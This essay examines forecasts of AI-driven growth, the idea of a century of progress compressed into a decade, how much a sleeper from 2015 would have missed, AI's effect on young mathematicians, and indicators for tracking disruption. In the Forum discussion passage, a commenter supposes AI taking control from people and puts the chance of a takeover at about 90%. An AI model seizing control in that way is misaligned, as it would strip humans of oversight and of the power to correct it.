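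*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. The paper compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long run.

The economists also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all factory work. They gave it a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth by 2050 was only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. AI has advanced a lot since the survey, so the 14% may be out of date, but the 3.5% forecast already assumes the scenario happens. The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, political conflict and shortages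 of chips and energy. These are good reasons to expect delay, but less convincing reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% two decades after robots have taken over nearly all factory work.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a position between the survey and the AI companies. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Growth that fast, they argue, would require AI to automate most of the economy quickly and speed up research, people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, companies to find buyers and invest, and AI-assisted cyberattacks to do little economic damage. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years. Even doubling incomes in that time would take growth of only 4.7% a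 year.

| Source | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Median economist in the survey | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI advances very rapidly | 3.5% by 2050 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario | 13% by 2040 |
| Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic | perhaps 10–15% |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 |

Forecasters who focus on the next few years worry that spending on AI could collapse. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey of macroeconomists from 30 November 2026 in which most answers pointed to continued growth, but respondents considered such a collapse the most likely cause of the next recession.

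Moll has also bet that American output per person won't rise by 15% or more in any year up to the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the odds as four to one against such a rise, so the other side breaks even on average if the chance of one is one in five. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound after a crash can't decide the bet. If Moll wins, the forecasts of yearly doublings in the early 2030s will have been wrong, but Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with 13% growth in 2040, could still come true.

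## What do these measures tell us about disruption from advanced AI?

Even if Moll wins his bet and output never jumps by 15% in a year, AI could cause serious disruption by forcing people to make important decisions too quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, illustrate this danger by asking readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and debates of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

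### A century in a decade

In this version of history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

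MacAskill and Moorhouse's main point is that if technology moved ten times faster, thought and politics wouldn't keep up. If they did, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed timetables. For example, they note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the speed, technology would advance as much in those 15 days as it now does in 150.

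They describe an equivalent case in which technology takes the usual century to advance but people are awake for only 100 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day of 16 hours and 40 minutes.

Both pictures allow the same amount of thought per invention, but the sleepy century is gentler in that it still has 25 American presidential elections and enough time for children to grow up and replace people who learned the old ways. A compressed decade would have two or three elections, and nobody born during it would reach adulthood by its end.

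Urban asks how many years it takes for enough change to build up that a time traveller would die of shock. MacAskill and Moorhouse start with a set amount of change and ask what people would have to decide as it happened, and how fast. They don't need to define a lethal shock, and their scenario could be dangerous with far less change than a DPU. Urban's most recent unit took 265 years, so a traveller might survive a jump across a century's worth of change, but a government living through that change could still mishandle a nuclear crisis.

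### Could it happen?

The amount of research people do grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount AI systems could do is growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the same power can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model each year. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year, at that rate it would do 25% of this year's human total next year and more than six times that total the year after.

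A rough calculation suggests that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to reach 500 times today's level by the end of the decade. Ideas get harder to find, so a century of progress at the normal pace takes growing research effort, which rises about fiftyfold at 4% a year. Making the same progress in a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort at each stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model, which also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, gives at least 600 times today's level.

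They raise this to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about 10 million-fold in the decade after it matches human research. That scenario assumes that companies can't make training runs any bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI.

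The argument applies only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research involves. Before then, extra copies help much less, because even a million of them can't make up for choosing poor experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years.

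Thorstad's complaint that such forecasts rest on poorly supported growth assumptions seems partly right here. Researchers have measured the growth in computing power fairly well, but not how far more AI copies would lead to more discoveries. AI researchers also tend to expect a slower change. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked them how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster after machines could outperform people at every task. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

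In response to the worry that experiments are slow, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes "a century of progress" less impressive. If nine of ten equally important fields advance by ten years in a decade and the tenth advances by 910, the average is 100 years, although nothing unusual has happened in nine of the fields. The bottlenecks that Fisher and Severini describe would also limit how much those nine could gain from the tenth.

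A commenter discussing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the other dangers hardly matter if AI takes control from people, and that the paper never considers a pause in AI development. Moorhouse replied that couples don't spend their whole wedding budget on car safety, even though a crash on the way would ruin the day. The analogy works only if the risk is small, and the commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90%. But anyone who wants a pause has even more reason to worry about slow institutions, because governments would have to agree on one in time.

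### Someone who fell asleep in 2015

In January 2015, Urban suggested that another DPU might occur by 2030. Enough time has passed to test this by imagining an American office worker who fell asleep that month and woke up in December 2026, about three-quarters of the way through that period.

Talking to a computer would probably astonish the sleeper most. In the Gizmodo Australia version of his post, Urban called telling a dog from a cat "spectacularly difficult" for a computer, and said that Google was spending billions trying to make one understand a paragraph from a six-year-old's picture book. He exaggerated the first problem, since programs could already sort photographs of cats and dogs quite reliably. The sleeper could now photograph the picture book, discuss its plot aloud with a phone and ask for a sequel in Portuguese. The phone could also write a working computer program. In some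 cities, the sleeper could take a driverless taxi.

At home, the sleeper's taps, cooker and washing machine would work as they did in 2015. Most American cars still burn petrol, airliners fly no faster, and life expectancy is still about 79. Few employees use AI at work every day, so many of the sleeper's friends would describe their jobs much as they did before.

The test of living independently gives a rough idea of how much help the sleeper would need. The times below are guesses.

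| Task | Time before they could manage alone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buy food | A day | An expired bank card |
| Cross town | A day | Tickets and parking that need an app |
| Use their bank account | A few days | Security codes sent to an old phone number |
| See a doctor | A few weeks | Lapsed insurance |
| Work as a nurse or plumber | Weeks or months | A lapsed licence and some new equipment |
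| Work as a programmer | Several months, perhaps longer | AI now writes much of the code |

Most of these delays come from being away rather than from new technology. Someone who slept from 1978 to 1990 would also have woken up to an expired card and lapsed insurance. Only the programmer would have to relearn a large part of the job, and even they would be far better off than a farm worker brought from 1750 to 2015.

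Someone who slept from 1900 to 2000 would have missed the spread of cars, antibiotics, television and computers, and the sleeper of 2015 clearly missed much less. This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's ten-year doubling, under which the sleeper of 2015 would have missed about three and a half times as much progress as there was in the whole twentieth century.

A full DPU by 2030, Urban's date, looks very unlikely, because people can't rebuild houses, roads, farms and hospitals that quickly. It isn't quite ruled out, though, because change has been uneven. If the sleeper had woken in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, they would have found better phones and the aftermath of a pandemic, but little technology they couldn't have imagined. Most of the surprises came in the last four years, and the next four could bring more.

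### Mathematicians in 2026

A mathematician who slept for less than a year could have woken up to a changed profession. In February 2026, the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted Hairer in a post on Computational Complexity (2026) and compared AI to an early-career graduate student, but warned that this could change quickly. In March, a Berkeley graduate student guessed in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that AI might produce work at the level of many PhD theses by 2030.

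By October, AI could produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). In November, a number theorist at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The work took about six weeks. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would solve it together in around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

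Young mathematicians had begun to reconsider their careers before that proof. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9% said it had risen. About three-quarters expected a harder search for a permanent job, and a similar share felt less motivated to do research. DeepTech reports that about 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, although more than half of those who used AI for research disliked using it.

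These answers show the direction of change but not its size. If 70% of respondents had lowered their chance of staying by ten percentage points and 9% had raised it by ten, the average would have fallen by only about six points. DeepTech's headline that 70% of graduate students are thinking of quitting therefore overstates the result. The survey also began within one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. In August, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found many optimists among more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming students to prominent professors.

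Even so, this looks like the uneven acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. An American PhD usually takes five or six years, so most students finishing in 2026 chose mathematics before ChatGPT existed. Universities have started to respond. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to change how they hire and evaluate people, and Etingof and Gerovitch want them to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams, since a published paper is no longer decisive evidence of ability. But training a new generation takes years, much longer than the weeks it takes to write recommendations.

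People can also change their career plans long before jobs change. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that a fall in graduate enrolment may be five to seven years away. In Britain, Prospects' *AI and Early Careers* (2026) found that many young people were at least considering changing their plans because of AI, while most employers expected entry-level hiring to stay stable for three years.

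Mathematics was unusually exposed to disruption from AI because computers can check many proofs, and mathematicians don't need a laboratory, a building permit or a patient's consent to do their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse had named mathematics among the fields where AI would speed up progress most. The effects of AI on mathematics are therefore a better guide to its possible effects on programming than on nursing.

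### What forecasters can take from each measure

| Measure | What a forecaster can use it for | Why it can't say when AI will disrupt people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Die Progress Unit | Questioning the assumption that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty | Nobody can measure the shock |
| Long-run population and output | Showing that growth rates can change greatly | The fitted curves have already missed their dates |
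| Lists of milestones | Finding past upheavals to study | The gaps depend on who made the list and when |
| Productivity | Checking whether technology is changing the whole economy | It averages over all workers and may rise late |
| Adoption lags | Estimating the delay between an invention and its use | Past inventions couldn't help people adopt them |
| AI time horizons | Judging which tasks AI may soon be able to do | They leave out cost, trust and law |
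| A century in a decade | Finding decisions that people would have to rush | It assumes that AI can replace researchers |

None of these measures alone shows when advanced AI might cause disruption, how likely it is to do so, or who would be affected. Dates such as Roodman's depend on the model used to calculate them.

A forecast date means little unless the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI being able to do something, people using it, and society changing as a result. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a survey one year before.

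Forecasters need a track record to support a probability. If someone gives many events a 20% chance, we can check whether about a fifth of them happen. Nobody has such a record for upheavals caused by advanced AI, so a precise percentage chance of one mostly expresses a person's judgement.

National averages can't show who will be affected. American universities award only about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. If all of those graduates switched careers, national productivity would hardly change.

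### Better indicators

A useful indicator would change before the disruption is over and show where it is happening. For AI's effect on its own development, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a test that researchers could update as new data arrive. In simplified form, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or computing power if

return to research × AI's boost to research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

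Rough estimates put the first term at 1 and the last at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must be above about 0.15, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The current figure is around 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. Feedback of that strength amplifies progress from other causes but can't sustain an acceleration on its own.

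The 9% comes partly from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so its trend is more informative than its level. AI companies could improve the estimate by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

Crossing that threshold wouldn't necessarily disrupt work outside AI development, because AI might improve mainly at tasks that help to build AI. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect from AI on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. Forecasters therefore also need figures for each occupation, such as the number of junior vacancies and training applications, and the share of real tasks that AI completes to an employer's standard without help.

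The mathematicians' survey could become such an indicator if researchers asked the same people every few months for their chance of staying, as a percentage, and later recorded who left. They could do the same for translators, programmers and nurses. After a few years they would know how long before leaving people change their expectations, and in which jobs those expectations are usually wrong.

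For institutions, the most useful comparison is between how long a decision takes and how long the facts behind it stay true. If a safety rule takes two years to write and a new generation of AI models arrives every six months, four new generations will have arrived by the time officials finish it. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and suggest agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automated more than half of AI research. Officials would also have to agree beforehand on what to do when a trigger is reached, because they would have little time to debate it then.
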